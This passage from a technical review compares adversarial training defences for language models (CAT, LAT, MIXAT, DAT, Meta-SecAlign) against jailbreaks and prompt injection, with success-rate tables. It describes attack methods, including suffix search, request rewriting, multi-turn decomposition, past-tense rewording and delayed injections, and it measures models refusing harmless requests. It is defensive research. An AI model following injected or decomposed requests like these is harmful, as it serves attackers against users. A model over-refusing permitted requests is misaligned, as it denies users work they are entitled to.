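| Mistral 7B | None | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% |
| | CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 100% |

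CAT greatly reduced GCG's success on all three models, although it didn't train them on suffixes. It was less effective against PAIR, which rewrites the whole request, and didn't change PAIR's success rate on Phi-3-mini.

The perturbations caused the improvement against GCG. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma and Phi-3-mini with the CAPO loss but no attack, GCG's success rate changed by only 2.5 percentage points, down on one model and up on the other. But the attack used in training didn't have to search well. On Gemma, CAPO with a single PGD step lowered GCG's success rate by 62.5 points, compared with 52.5 points for the usual ten steps. This difference is only four requests, so a single step may not be better than ten, but nothing suggests it is much worse.

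Xhonneux and colleagues report that their methods need at least 299 times less computation than R2D2. That figure is for CAPO, and by their count of passes through the model, CAT needs about 700 times less. The saving in practice seems to be much smaller. *MIXAT* lists 128 GPU-hours for R2D2 and about 13 for CAT on a 7-billion-parameter model, a factor of ten. The pass count probably overstates R2D2's computation because it assumes that R2D2 runs five GCG steps on every harmful example at every training step.

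The paper also gives inconsistent values for the perturbation radius. The text gives 0.1 times the average embedding length for Gemma and Phi-3-mini, but a table of settings lists 0.3 for the CAT versions. Even the larger radius is less than a quarter of the distance between two average-length embeddings at right angles, so it would still exclude most token substitutions.

### Targeted latent training against jailbreaks

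Sheshadri and colleagues released a version of Llama 3 8B trained with targeted LAT, which pushes hidden states at several layers towards a harmful reply. *MIXAT* tested this model and trained another with the public LAT code. The table compares both models with CAT. The at-least-one rate covers seven attacks: the five shown, AutoDAN and the plain request. TAP is a branching version of PAIR that tries several rewritings at once.

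| Llama 3 8B | GCG | Persuasive rewriting | PAIR | TAP | Human jailbreaks | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 47.5% | 45% | 67.5% | 47.5% | 82.5% | 90% |
| CAT | 7.5% | 30% | 70% | 47.5% | 5% | 82.5% |
| LAT, released model | 0% | 22.5% | 20% | 10% | 25% | 40% |
| LAT, retrained | 17.5% | 30% | 37.5% | 20% | 52.5% | 67.5% |

The released LAT model resisted rewriting much better than the CAT model, which suggests that perturbing deeper layers may cover more of the effects that rewriting can have. But the two models also differ in training data and settings, and the retrained version lost about half of the improvement.

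LAT was even harder to tune on Zephyr. One retrained version had an at-least-one success rate of 97.5%, and its score on a set of easy science questions fell from 81% to 50%. Another lowered the at-least-one success rate to 52.5%, but it scored 23% on MMLU, where random guessing gives 25%.

### Perturbing rewritten requests

The method in *MIXAT* combines relaxed attacks with real text. For half of the harmful examples, the trainer first rewords the request with one of the 40 persuasion strategies and then applies ten steps of PGD to the embeddings of the new text. The other half receive the same perturbation without rewording. If $\mathcal{R}(x)$ is the set of rewritings of request $x$, the perturbation set for the first half is

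$$\{\,E(x')+\delta \;:\; x' \in \mathcal{R}(x),\ \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon\,\}$$

A variant called DualAT trains on rewritings and perturbations separately, so it never perturbs a rewritten request. The table gives results for Zephyr on 40 HarmBench requests. XSTest is a set of 250 harmless requests, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, designed to show whether a model refuses too often.

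| Trained on | GCG | Persuasive rewriting | PAIR | Human jailbreaks | At least one of seven | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 85% | 87.5% | 97.5% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| GCG suffixes (R2D2) | 0% | 65% | 7.5% | 45% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Perturbed requests (CAT) | 5% | 40% | 42.5% | 5% | 70% | 50.8% |
| Rewritings | 55% | 2.5% | 15% | 57.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
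| Both, separately (DualAT) | 10% | 2.5% | 15% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| Both, combined (MIXAT) | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 15% | 74.0% |
| MIXAT with some GCG suffixes | 2.5% | 0% | 5% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

Training on real text protected mainly against text similar to what the model was trained on. R2D2 stopped suffixes but not rewritings, and the model trained on rewritings did the reverse. Both models had an at-least-one success rate of 77.5%, so an attacker who can choose among the seven attacks would do equally well against either.

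Another experiment separated the effects of the perturbations and the rewritings. With the same short training schedule, training on only perturbed original requests gave an at-least-one rate of 75%, and training on unperturbed rewritings gave 77.5%. Training on perturbed rewritings, without the original requests, gave 12.5%. The perturbations lowered GCG's success rate from 55% to 2.5% and that of human jailbreaks from 57.5% to 10%, while the share of XSTest requests answered stayed at about 94%. In this case, training on a relaxed attack clearly protected the model against real text that was not used in training.

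The results were worse when the trainer perturbed requests with GCG suffixes instead of rewritings. GCG then succeeded on only 2.5% of requests to Zephyr, but PAIR succeeded on 50%, and the at-least-one rate was 70%, no better than CAT's. Adding a few GCG suffixes to the rewritings lowered the at-least-one rate on Zephyr from 15% to 7.5%. But GCG suffixes take a lot of compute to find, and adding them raised the training time on one GPU from about 2 hours to 16.

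Combining the two kinds of attack in each example also worked better than alternating between them. *MIXAT* compared its method with DualAT at nine ratios of rewritten to original requests. The at-least-one rate averaged 14% for MIXAT and 38% for DualAT, and MIXAT had the lower rate at eight of the nine ratios.

Attacking the current model also helps. When the trainer computed all the attacks in advance on the original model, the at-least-one rate rose from 15% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 55% on Llama 3 8B. But a finer search within the ball did not clearly help. Doubling the number of PGD steps and halving their size gave an at-least-one rate of 32.5% on Zephyr. Doubling the radius gave 12.5%.

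MIXAT's training used the same persuasion strategies as the persuasive rewriting attack, so that attack's 0% success rate doesn't test whether the method generalizes. The results for PAIR, GCG and human jailbreaks are more informative about generalization. MIXAT also did well on Qwen 2.5 32B, where at least one attack succeeded on 7.5% of requests, compared with 82.5% for CAT. It did much worse on Mistral 7B, where the rate was 52.5%.

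### What 40 requests can show

Each of the 40 requests accounts for 2.5 percentage points. If we treat them as a random sample of harmful requests, we can use Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions, to estimate the range of underlying rates that fit each result:

| Zephyr result | Successes out of 40 | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG against R2D2 | 0 | 0% | 0–9% |
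| Persuasive rewriting against R2D2 | 26 | 65% | 50–78% |
| GCG against the model trained on rewritings | 22 | 55% | 40–69% |
| At least one against R2D2 | 31 | 77.5% | 62–88% |
| At least one against CAT | 28 | 70% | 55–82% |
| At least one against MIXAT | 6 | 15% | 7–29% |
| At least one against MIXAT with GCG | 3 | 7.5% | 3–20% |

The gap between MIXAT and the two earlier methods is far too large to be chance. We can't tell from the data whether CAT is more robust than R2D2, or whether adding GCG suffixes to MIXAT helps on Zephyr. A paired comparison could be more precise, because all the models were tested on the same requests, but it would require each model's result on each request.

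The intervals leave out the randomness of the attacks, which can be just as large. *MIXAT* ran five of the attacks three times against the same CAT model. PAIR succeeded on 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% of requests, and at least one attack succeeded on 70%, 40% and 55%. An attacker who made all three runs would have broken at least 70% of the requests. Against the MIXAT model, at least one attack succeeded on 12.5%, 17.5% and 15% of requests in the three runs.

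This may explain why two papers report conflicting results for PAIR on the same 40 requests. Xhonneux and colleagues report that PAIR succeeds on 60% of requests to R2D2 and 10% of requests to their own Zephyr model trained with CAT. *MIXAT* reports the opposite order, with 7.5% for R2D2 and 42.5% for CAT. Differences in how the two papers set up PAIR could also have contributed.

A larger test confirmed the main result, but this time some attacks succeeded against the MIXAT model. *MIXAT* ran the plain request and four automated attacks, excluding GCG, on 240 HarmBench requests. At least one of these five succeeded on 56% of requests to the CAT model and 6.7% of requests to the MIXAT model. None of the five had succeeded against the MIXAT model on the original 40 requests. If the underlying rate were 6.7%, a sample of 40 would contain no successes about 6% of the time.

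Technical choices also affect the results. The main tests stored each model weight in 4 bits to save memory. When *MIXAT* trained and tested Zephyr without this compression, the at-least-one rate was 90% for CAT and 22.5% for MIXAT. The reported CAT and MIXAT models all used the public CAT code, which had a bug that let gradients from the attack leak into the weight update. Fixing the bug made no significant difference in later tests.

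*MIXAT* reports the same attack rates in its May 2025 preprint and in its final version, published at NeurIPS 2025. The final version still gives MIXAT's at-least-one rate on Zephyr as 12.5% in the text and 15% in the table. The 12.5% figure matches a count that excludes human jailbreaks.

### Separating poor search from missing requests

Distributional adversarial training (DAT), which Hu and colleagues introduced in February 2026, tries to close the coverage gap. Let $R_{\text{pop}}$ be the average worst-case loss over all harmful requests that people might make, $R_{\text{emp}}$ the same average over the training requests only, and $\hat R$ the average loss that the attack actually finds on them. Their split of the error then amounts to

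$$R_{\text{pop}}-\hat R \;=\; \underbrace{(R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{emp}})}_{\text{missing requests}} \;+\; \underbrace{(R_{\text{emp}}-\hat R)}_{\text{poor search}}$$

Suppose the three values are 3.0, 1.8 and 1.5. A perfect inner search would raise the measured loss from 1.5 to 1.8, but it would still not detect the remaining 1.2.

DAT uses a diffusion language model to write more requests. For each of 100 harmful replies, Hu and colleagues sampled 1,000 prompts that might lead to it, tested them on the target model, and kept the 16 that produced the most harmful replies. They then ran continuous adversarial training on the resulting 1,600 prompts. They limited the perturbations only by the number of attack steps, not by a radius, which gave them one less setting to tune.

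Hu and colleagues also prove a bound on the error from using the diffusion model's prompts in place of real ones. Let $R_{\text{diff}}$ be the average worst-case loss over the diffusion model's prompts. If the loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, then

$$|R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{diff}}| \;\le\; 2M\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is an average distance between two distributions, not a radius. The distributions are the diffusion model's prompts for a given harmful reply and the prompts that people would really write, and the average is over replies. The distance is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of prompts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

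The bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is small, because two averages of numbers between $-M$ and $M$ can't differ by more than $2M$ anyway. If 60% of real prompts are of kinds that the diffusion model never generates, $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.6. With $M=5$, the bound then allows an error of at least 6 out of a possible 10. The theorem assumes that the diffusion model is accurate but doesn't establish how accurate it is.

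The theorem also fits the actual training only loosely. The training loss uses log-probabilities, which are unbounded, and Hu and colleagues removed the thresholds that CAT uses to limit them. They also trained on the best 16 of every 1,000 prompts, while the theorem concerns all the prompts the diffusion model would write. Even a perfect diffusion model would guarantee only a good average. If one natural prompt in a million makes the chatbot explain how to open the neighbour's lock, the average barely changes, but a burglar can still use that prompt.

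The experiments used 100 requests from JailbreakBench. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. Best-of-N scrambles words and characters at random, and the diffusion attack samples prompts the same way DAT's training does.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Plain request | Diffusion attack | Any of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% |
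| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% |
| MIXAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% |
| Diffusion prompts without perturbations | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% |

DAT's lead comes entirely from the diffusion attack, which resembles its training data. The other four columns add up to 17% for CAT, 10% for MIXAT and 18% for DAT, and these sums are upper limits on the combined rate for those attacks. DAT therefore has no visible advantage on the attacks it didn't train on. Hu and colleagues motivate their method with requests in the past tense and in other languages, but their main results include neither. Testing on such requests would better show whether DAT has closed the coverage gap or has mainly learned to resist one more attack.

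The quality of the prompts mattered more than their number. When Hu and colleagues trained on one effective diffusion prompt per harmful reply, the diffusion attack succeeded 54% of the time, and with 16 it succeeded 22% of the time. When they trained on the 16 least effective prompts out of 1,000, it succeeded 61% of the time. Searching for real text that defeats the model therefore helps, at least when the test uses text from the same source.

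### Reweighting examples and dropping the target reply

Two later methods change other parts of the training. WARDEN, which Zhang and colleagues published in May 2026, keeps the attack and gives more weight to the examples on which it did best. If $L_i$ is the adversarial loss on example $i$ of $n$, the method replaces the average loss with

$$\tau \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{L_i/\tau}\right)$$

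and adds a term that helps set $\tau$ during training. This has the same form as the loss that the winners of the Trojan Detection Challenge used to emphasize the least likely token in a target. For losses of 1, 1, 1 and 4, the last example has 87% of the influence on the weight update at $\tau=1$ and 31% at $\tau=10$. An ordinary average would give it 25%.

WARDEN helped most where the original method had left many failures. Adding WARDEN to CAPO lowered the attack success rate, averaged over four kinds of test prompt, from 44% to 21% on Mistral 7B and from 23% to 12% on Zephyr. On Llama 3 8B, one version of WARDEN lowered the rate for CAT from 6% to 0%, but the model answered only 65% of harmless commands. Another version lowered the rate to 4.5% and kept the model about as useful as before.

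WARDEN's tests used plain requests, human jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG, but not the rewriting attacks that work best against CAT. In *MIXAT*, these four succeed against the released Zephyr CAT model less than 4% of the time on average, but at least one of the seven attacks tested succeeds on 70% of requests. WARDEN's results therefore don't show whether reweighting, which can only emphasize failures that the training attack has found, helps against rewriting attacks.

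The other method concerns the objective gap. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* that most latent attacks aim for a fixed harmful reply, so the model keeps training against much the same behaviour. Real jailbreaks can produce many kinds of harmful reply, including role-play, code and answers in other languages.

Their attack has no target reply. It learns several vectors $v_1,\dots,v_K$ of length 1 and adds one at a time, multiplied by a fixed strength, to the hidden states at an early layer. For each vector $v_k$, it measures the average change $c_k$ at a deeper layer over a batch of harmful requests. It chooses the vectors to maximize the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix $[c_1,\dots,c_K]$. Two changes of length 1 give a nuclear norm of 2 if they are at right angles, but only about 1.4 if they point in the same direction.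 The attack therefore favours changes that are large, consistent across requests and different from each other. The model then learns to refuse harmful requests whichever vector the attack adds, and to answer harmless ones as before.

Chen and colleagues report better resistance to jailbreaks on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, without excessive refusals. They also found that their attack produced a wider range of replies than earlier latent attacks. However, the attack's objective does not require harmful replies, so a large shift towards gibberish would count as a success, as it would in untargeted LAT. Like other latent attacks, the attack may also train the model on hidden states that no real prompt produces.

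### The cost in refused harmless requests

A chatbot that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so a fair comparison of training methods has to account for refusals. Multiple-choice tests are a poor measure of them. CAT, MIXAT and R2D2 all score within 1.5 percentage points of Zephyr on MMLU, but on XSTest, R2D2 answers 34% of requests and CAT about half, compared with 99% for Zephyr. Another language model rated the quality of open-ended answers at 60 out of 100 for Zephyr, 53 for CAT, 52 for MIXAT and 42 for R2D2.

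MIXAT makes models refuse more harmless requests, and the size of this effect varies a lot between models and training runs. On Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B, it reduces the share of XSTest requests answered from about 98% to 40%. Three Zephyr models trained with different random seeds answered 63%, 74% and 88%. All three had the same at-least-one rate of 12.5% against the attacks tested, so the extra refusals in the first model came with no measurable gain in robustness.

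Hu and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour, so that they could compare methods at similar levels of refusal. DAT resisted the diffusion attack better than CAT and MIXAT at each level. When they tuned DAT to answer almost as many harmless requests as the original model, it was still about as robust as the earlier methods. At its usual settings, DAT answers fewer harmless requests. Its XSTest score on Qwen 2.5 14B is 46%, compared with 75% for the original model and 54% for CAT. These scores aren't comparable with those in *MIXAT*, since the same Llama 3 8B without adversarial training scores 98% in one paper and 66% in the other.

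Developers can also adjust the balance between robustness and usefulness after training. These methods store their weight changes separately from the original model, so the changes can be scaled up or down. On Zephyr, *MIXAT* found that applying between half and all of the change kept most of the robustness with little loss of usefulness. Scaling it beyond its full size made the model refuse too much.

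### Whether the protection extends to unfamiliar text

Training on relaxed attacks also protects against some text that looks very different from the training data. In the DAT experiments, training on diffusion prompts alone left Llama 3 8B open to Best-of-N, which succeeded on 88% of requests. Adding embedding perturbations lowered this to 0% and reduced GCG's success rate from 20% to 8%. *MIXAT* also tested CAT against requests disguised as code or drawn with keyboard characters. CAT reduced the success rate of the code disguise from 96.5% to 0.2% on Qwen 2.5 14B, and that of the drawings from 68% to 2% on Llama 3 8B.

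These results might reflect a general tendency to refuse strange input, because the CAT models also refuse about half of the harmless requests in XSTest. Sending harmless requests in the same disguises would help test this. If the CAT model answers a disguised request for a cake recipe but refuses one about the neighbour's lock, its refusal depends on the harmful content. If it refuses both, the low attack success rate is weak evidence of robustness.

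The evidence is much weaker for fluent rewritings. On Llama 3 8B, CAT left TAP's success rate at 47.5%, and PAIR's rose from 67.5% to 70%. The share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded fell only from 90% to 82.5%, a difference of three requests. Perturbing a request's embeddings evidently does little to protect this model against the same request in other words, which fits the argument that CAT's small balls contain few other prompts. Perturbations protected much better against rewriting when the trainer applied them to requests that had already been rewritten.

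Models trained with CAT may even share the same weaknesses. *MIXAT* tested prompts that TAP had found against the CAT version of Zephyr on the CAT version of Llama 3 8B. They worked on 47.5% of requests, almost as many as the 50% that TAP reached when it attacked that model directly. Prompts found against ordinary Zephyr worked on only 17.5% of requests to the same model. The prompts found against the CAT version of Zephyr worked on only 22.5% of requests to ordinary Llama 3 8B, which suggests that they aren't simply stronger. Gaps in the training data are a more likely explanation, because both CAT models had trained on the same harmful requests.

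## Trained models attacked again by adaptive attackers and by people

The designers of a defence, or of a rival to it, measured most of the success rates in these training experiments by running existing attacks. An adaptive attacker first studies the defence, then chooses an attack to suit it and keeps revising it. Researchers have attacked several trained models this way, and people have attacked some of them by hand. Nearly all the models failed far more often than in their first tests.

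### Why a defence's own tests are weak evidence

SecAlign uses DPO to teach a model to ignore instructions hidden in the material it reads. In each pair of replies, the preferred one obeys the user and the other obeys the injected instruction. *SecAlign* (2024) reports that optimized injections succeeded 89% and 97% of the time on undefended models, while the strongest injections succeeded 1% and 8% of the time after training. GCG's loss fell almost to zero on StruQ, an older defence of the same kind, but stayed high on SecAlign. That could mean few working injections remained, or that GCG could no longer find them.

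*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found that the original success rates for both defences were based mainly on one injected instruction, to print a particular word. On a broader test set, a version of GCG adapted to the two defences succeeded about 20 percentage points more often than ordinary GCG. Results for the same attack can also differ widely. StruQ's reported failure rate under GCG was 4%, but *May I have your Attention?* (2025) reports about 60%. Different models and scoring may explain part of the gap.

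*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences on agents, which are models that can use tools such as email. One defence was a form of adversarial fine-tuning that trained the agent only on injections that had already failed, which is nearly the opposite of training on the worst case. It still lowered the success rate of the standard injections from 56% to 12% on an agent built on Vicuna 7B. Zhan and colleagues then used GCG to find a string that made the fine-tuned agent start calling the attacker's tool when added to the injection. The success rate rose above 50%, as it did for the other seven defences. The fine-tuned agent often wrote the target opening without carrying out the injected task, so the objective gap probably limited the attack's success.

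### Three training-based defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*

Three of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked in October 2025 rely on training the model. The table gives the original success rates and the new ones.

| Defence | Aimed at | Original success rate | New success rate | Attack used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Jailbreaks | Near 0% | 100% | Reinforcement learning |
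| StruQ | Prompt injection | Near 0% | 100% | Reinforcement learning |
| Meta-SecAlign | Prompt injection | 2% | 96% | Genetic search with a language model |

The rates aren't comparable between defences, because each test followed the setup in that defence's original paper. For StruQ, the attacker only had to make the model produce a chosen word. The Meta-SecAlign test used 80 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides injections in emails, calendar entries and similar data, and the attacker had to make an assistant misuse its tools.

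Nasr and colleagues got a result close to the original 2% for Meta-SecAlign when they ran AgentDojo's stock injection on their own test cases, where it succeeded 5% of the time. The defence usually stopped that injection, but the attacker could write a different one. Many of the successful attacks on the trained defences imitated instructions from the system's operator. The genetic search also tried other languages, encodings and file formats, and Nasr and colleagues noticed no strategy that was new to the literature.

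They didn't use a gradient attack on any of these three defences. They judged such attacks on text "still unreliable", because small changes in wording can have large and unpredictable effects on a model's behaviour. *Claudini* has since weakened this judgement for short target outputs, because its gradient-based algorithms succeeded in every test case on Meta-SecAlign-70B.

Other attackers have confirmed that Meta-SecAlign is vulnerable. *PISmith* (2026) found that fixed injections rarely worked on the 8-billion-parameter version, but an earlier reinforcement-learning attack reached a 70% success rate with ten tries, and *PISmith*'s own attack did better still. *Learning to Inject* (2026) also used reinforcement learning, against the 70-billion-parameter version. It argues that such an attacker will learn to write prompts outside the training data of any defence trained on a fixed set of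 attacks, and notes that Meta-SecAlign's designers had tried to prevent this by varying where the injection appeared.

### People against automated search

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In 29 scenarios, the participants and the genetic search attacked the same system. The search succeeded in 20 of them (69%), with up to 800 queries each. In every scenario, at least one participant succeeded.

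Both sides could insert any text in the same place, so the search missed injections that existed in nine scenarios. This directly measures a search gap, much like the tests with planted solutions. Most of the scenarios involved filters or protective prompts rather than adversarial training, so the comparison is better evidence about the attackers than about trained models.

The comparison favours people in one respect, because it counts hundreds of participants as a single attacker but gives the search only one run per scenario. Nasr and colleagues found that the search's results varied a lot between runs, and they expect restarting it would help considerably. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Participants also spent different amounts of effort on different scenarios.

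### Whether the result applies to CAT, LAT and MIXAT

Nasr and colleagues compare the three trained defences to early work on image models, where training on weak or precomputed attacks failed once attackers adapted. They add that only searching for attacks during training has made image models meaningfully robust, and only against the kinds of attack used in that search.

Nasr and colleagues didn't test CAT, LAT or MIXAT, which do run an inner search against the current model, so their results don't show that these methods fail. Still, the comparison with images gives little reassurance about real text. If training protects only against the kind of attack used in the inner search, CAT should resist small shifts in embeddings, but few prompts correspond to such shifts.

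Hu and colleagues and *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* report the newest automated results on these models, using prompts written by diffusion models. The prompts succeeded on between 77% and 98% of requests to the versions of Llama 3 8B trained with CAT, LAT or MIXAT. They also worked on a second base model, Qwen 2.5 14B, where they succeeded on 92% of requests to the CAT version and 75% to the MIXAT version, compared with 9% and 5% for GCG.

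These tests are only partly independent. Both papers share authors with the paper that introduced CAT, and Hu and colleagues were proposing a competing method. On the other hand, the diffusion model generated its prompts without access to the trained models, so an attack adapted to those models might be even more effective. A filter for strange text would probably miss the prompts, because they are about as predictable to language models as ordinary user requests.

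### Multi-turn attacks by people

The strongest independent evidence about LAT comes from the human attacks in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024). Li, Han and colleagues hired experienced red-teamers to attack defended versions of Llama 3 8B through conversation. Up to three people tried each of 240 HarmBench requests. Each person had 30 minutes per request and saw only the model's replies.

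| Defence | Six automated attacks combined | People | Average time per successful human attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAT | 10.0% | 75.4% | 17.3 minutes |
| Circuit breakers | 8.3% | 51.7% | 13.9 minutes |
| DERTA | 68.3% | 87.9% | 12.6 minutes |

DERTA trains a model to switch to a refusal even after it has begun a harmful reply. The automated attacks included GCG and PAIR at their default settings, and each had only one turn of conversation. The human success rates are probably conservative, because a jailbreak counted only if a human reviewer and then an automated judge accepted it. The judge rejected about 11% of the LAT jailbreaks that the reviewers had accepted.

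About 92% of the successful human attacks needed more than one turn. In one common tactic, each message looked harmless, but together they amounted to a harmful request. For example, a burglar might ask how locks work, then what locksmiths do when a customer has lost a key, and then for more detail about one step. The attackers could also adapt to how each model responded. Some reported that a trick that often worked on a commercial defence almost never worked on the LAT model, so they found other tricks.

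Li and colleagues warn against comparing the two columns directly, because people cost far more than automated attacks and had multiple turns. They also don't report a human success rate for ordinary Llama 3 8B, so we can't tell how much LAT helped. One red-teamer found the LAT model only marginally harder to break than ordinary Llama 3, but another considered it stronger than most models they had attacked.

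Training on conversations may close much of this gap. *TRACE* (2026) trains a model to reason about where a conversation is heading. This reduced the average success rate of seven multi-turn attacks from about 75% to 14.5%. The two attacks that weren't used in training succeeded about 20% of the time. However, these results come from the paper's own tests, and nobody appears to have repeated them with human attackers.

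### Rewording and translation

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, used a language model to rewrite harmful requests as questions about the past, with 20 attempts per request. One target was R2D2, a model trained against GCG suffixes. Its attack success rate rose from 23% for direct requests to 98% when GPT-4 judged the responses, and from 21% to 56% when Llama 3 70B did. The size of the increase therefore depends on which judge decides what counts as harmful.

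R2D2 may have failed partly because the requests were reworded as questions, and the past tense may not be the main reason. Questions about the future worked almost as well according to GPT-4 (94%) and somewhat better according to Llama 3 (65%). Both rewordings turn commands into questions, and Xhonneux and colleagues found cases where R2D2 refused a command but complied when they asked politely. Rewording the requests as questions in the present tense would test this explanation.

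*PAST2HARM* (2026) argues that models in general are vulnerable to harmful requests written in the past tense because most refusal examples are in the present tense. Experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo support this. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned the model to refuse past-tense versions of 50 requests and tested it on 50 others. When refusals made up 2% of the fine-tuning data, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 24%. At 5%, it fell to zero, but the model then refused 22% of borderline harmless requests, up from 3%.

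No one appears to have published results for past-tense attacks on CAT, LAT or MIXAT. There is also little evidence on how well trained defences in general withstand translation attacks. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) reports that most earlier research was limited to English and didn't test attacks against defences.

Against commercial models, translation alone may matter less than multi-turn conversation. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, found that simply translating a request into one of four African languages was ineffective. Multi-turn conversations produced harmful replies 41.8% to 70.9% of the time in Kiswahili and 52.7% to 83.6% in English, depending on the model. Human attackers raised the average over all the languages from 59.8% to 75.8%. Marx and Dunaiski think poor machine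 translation had limited the automated attacks. The models they name, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are now old, and the results don't show how models trained with CAT or LAT would respond to the same conversations.

### Whether the attacker left the perturbation set

To fix these failures, a trainer needs to know whether the new attack found a worse input in the set searched during training or used a wider set. A better inner search can help in the first case, but it can't add conversations to a set that contains only single requests.

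*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* is an example of the first kind. It keeps GCG's usual suffix length and search settings but changes what the attack optimizes. At each step, the target model writes several replies and a judge scores them for harm. The attack favours suffixes that make the harmful replies more likely and the harmless ones less likely, instead of aiming only for a reply with a fixed opening.

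This raised GCG's success rate against circuit breakers from 2% to 23%. The rate reached 50% on a subset of requests where the attack started from harmful replies that the undefended model had already given. Scoring a candidate against several replies takes more computation, so the budgets weren't equal. But on undefended Llama 3 8B, even random token swaps selected with the new objective beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin. GCG's low success rate therefore came largely from the objective gap and less from its gradients.

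The table sorts the main results by the inputs available to the stronger attack. Each row compares that attack with a weaker one on the same model or scenarios.

| Target | Weaker attack | Stronger attack | Inputs available to the stronger attack | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | GCG, 2% | GCG with judged replies, 23% | The same suffixes | Objective |
| 29 AgentDojo scenarios | Genetic search, 69% | People, 100% | The same injected text | Search |
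| Meta-SecAlign | Stock injections, 2% | Genetic search, 96% | Any injected text | Set |
| LAT | Six automated attacks, 10% | People, 75% | Whole conversations | Set |
| R2D2 | Direct requests, 23% | Past-tense questions, 98% | Reworded requests | Set or coverage |
| CAT | GCG, 4% | Diffusion prompts, 88% | Reworded requests | Set or coverage |

*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes an especially clear set gap. Meta-SecAlign's training covered only single turns, while the paper's injections tell the assistant to wait for a later message from the user before doing anything harmful. Over 2,002 test conversations, Meta-SecAlign-70B never obeyed an injection immediately, but it carried out 11.8% of the delayed ones on the next turn. By then the malicious instruction was part of the conversation history, and the new message came from the real user.

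For CAT, LAT and R2D2, the large failures came from inputs outside the set used in training. Running PGD for more steps inside CAT's small balls would not have produced a three-turn conversation or a question about the past. But these results don't show that the inner search was good enough within that set. Attacking the CAT and LAT models with the algorithms from *Claudini* would help test whether GCG's success rates are low because the models are robust or because GCG is a weak search.

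### The value of raising an attacker's costs

Nasr and colleagues judge a defence only by whether it can be broken, deliberately ignoring how much computing power the attack takes. They assume the attacker has plenty, as security researchers usually do. In their view, a defence that fails after a day on a cluster of GPUs doesn't offer the kind of security that cryptography does.

A developer may still value training that only slows attackers down, and Meta-SecAlign did make attacks somewhat harder. In the cases where the genetic search succeeded, it needed a median of 37 queries to find its first working injection, compared with 14 for the undefended Llama 3.3 70B. The stock injection succeeded 5% of the time instead of 35%, so the training also stopped many attackers who only copy known injections. It didn't make the assistant less useful on AgentDojo, where Meta-SecAlign completed 73% of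 ordinary tasks and the undefended model completed 57%.

Making an attack require more queries helps most when the developer can detect them. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of getting the attacker banned. An attacker who needs 14 attempts then has about a 49% chance of finishing without being banned, and one who needs 37 has a 15% chance. This advantage disappears if the attacker can open new accounts freely or practise on a downloaded copy of the model.

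Later attackers may not have to repeat the first attacker's work, because somebody who spends 17 minutes breaking a LAT model can publish the conversation for others to copy. An attacker can also generate diffusion prompts once and try them on many models. It takes more of these prompts to break adversarially trained models, but 2,000 per request were enough to break most of them. Li and colleagues add that a real attacker may want answers to only a few harmful questions, and so can spend far longer than 30 minutes on each.

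Defences can also make models less useful to honest users. One red-teamer in that study wrote that they wouldn't want to use any of the defended models because all of them were too cautious. If a defence delays an attacker by a quarter of an hour but denies ordinary users answers every day, a developer may reasonably decide against it. The same delay might be worth far more when a request could help someone cause mass casualties, especially if it gives a monitor time to notice the conversation.

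## What developers report from deployed models

Companies that deploy language models have far more computing power than academic researchers, and they can attack and retrain their own models as often as they like. Most of what they report concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker gives the model instructions meant to override its original ones. In a direct injection, the attacker types these instructions into the chat. In an indirect injection, the attacker hides them in something the model will read, such as an email telling a user's assistant to forward the user's front door code.

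### The attacks used in training

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes four search-based attacks that produced injections for training Gemini 2.5. One is TAP, the branching version of PAIR's rewriting attack. In Actor-Critic, one model writes injections and another suggests improvements, based on the probability that the target will do what the attacker wants. Beam Search adds random tokens to a plain instruction and keeps those that raise this probability. In early tests it was more efficient than GCG at finding injections that worked across many prompts, so Google dropped GCG. The fourth method gives a language model examples of earlier successful injections and has it write thousands more.

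Shi and colleagues paired each successful injection with a safe reply and fine-tuned the model on the pairs, alongside reinforcement learning. They don't say how many rounds of attack and training they ran.

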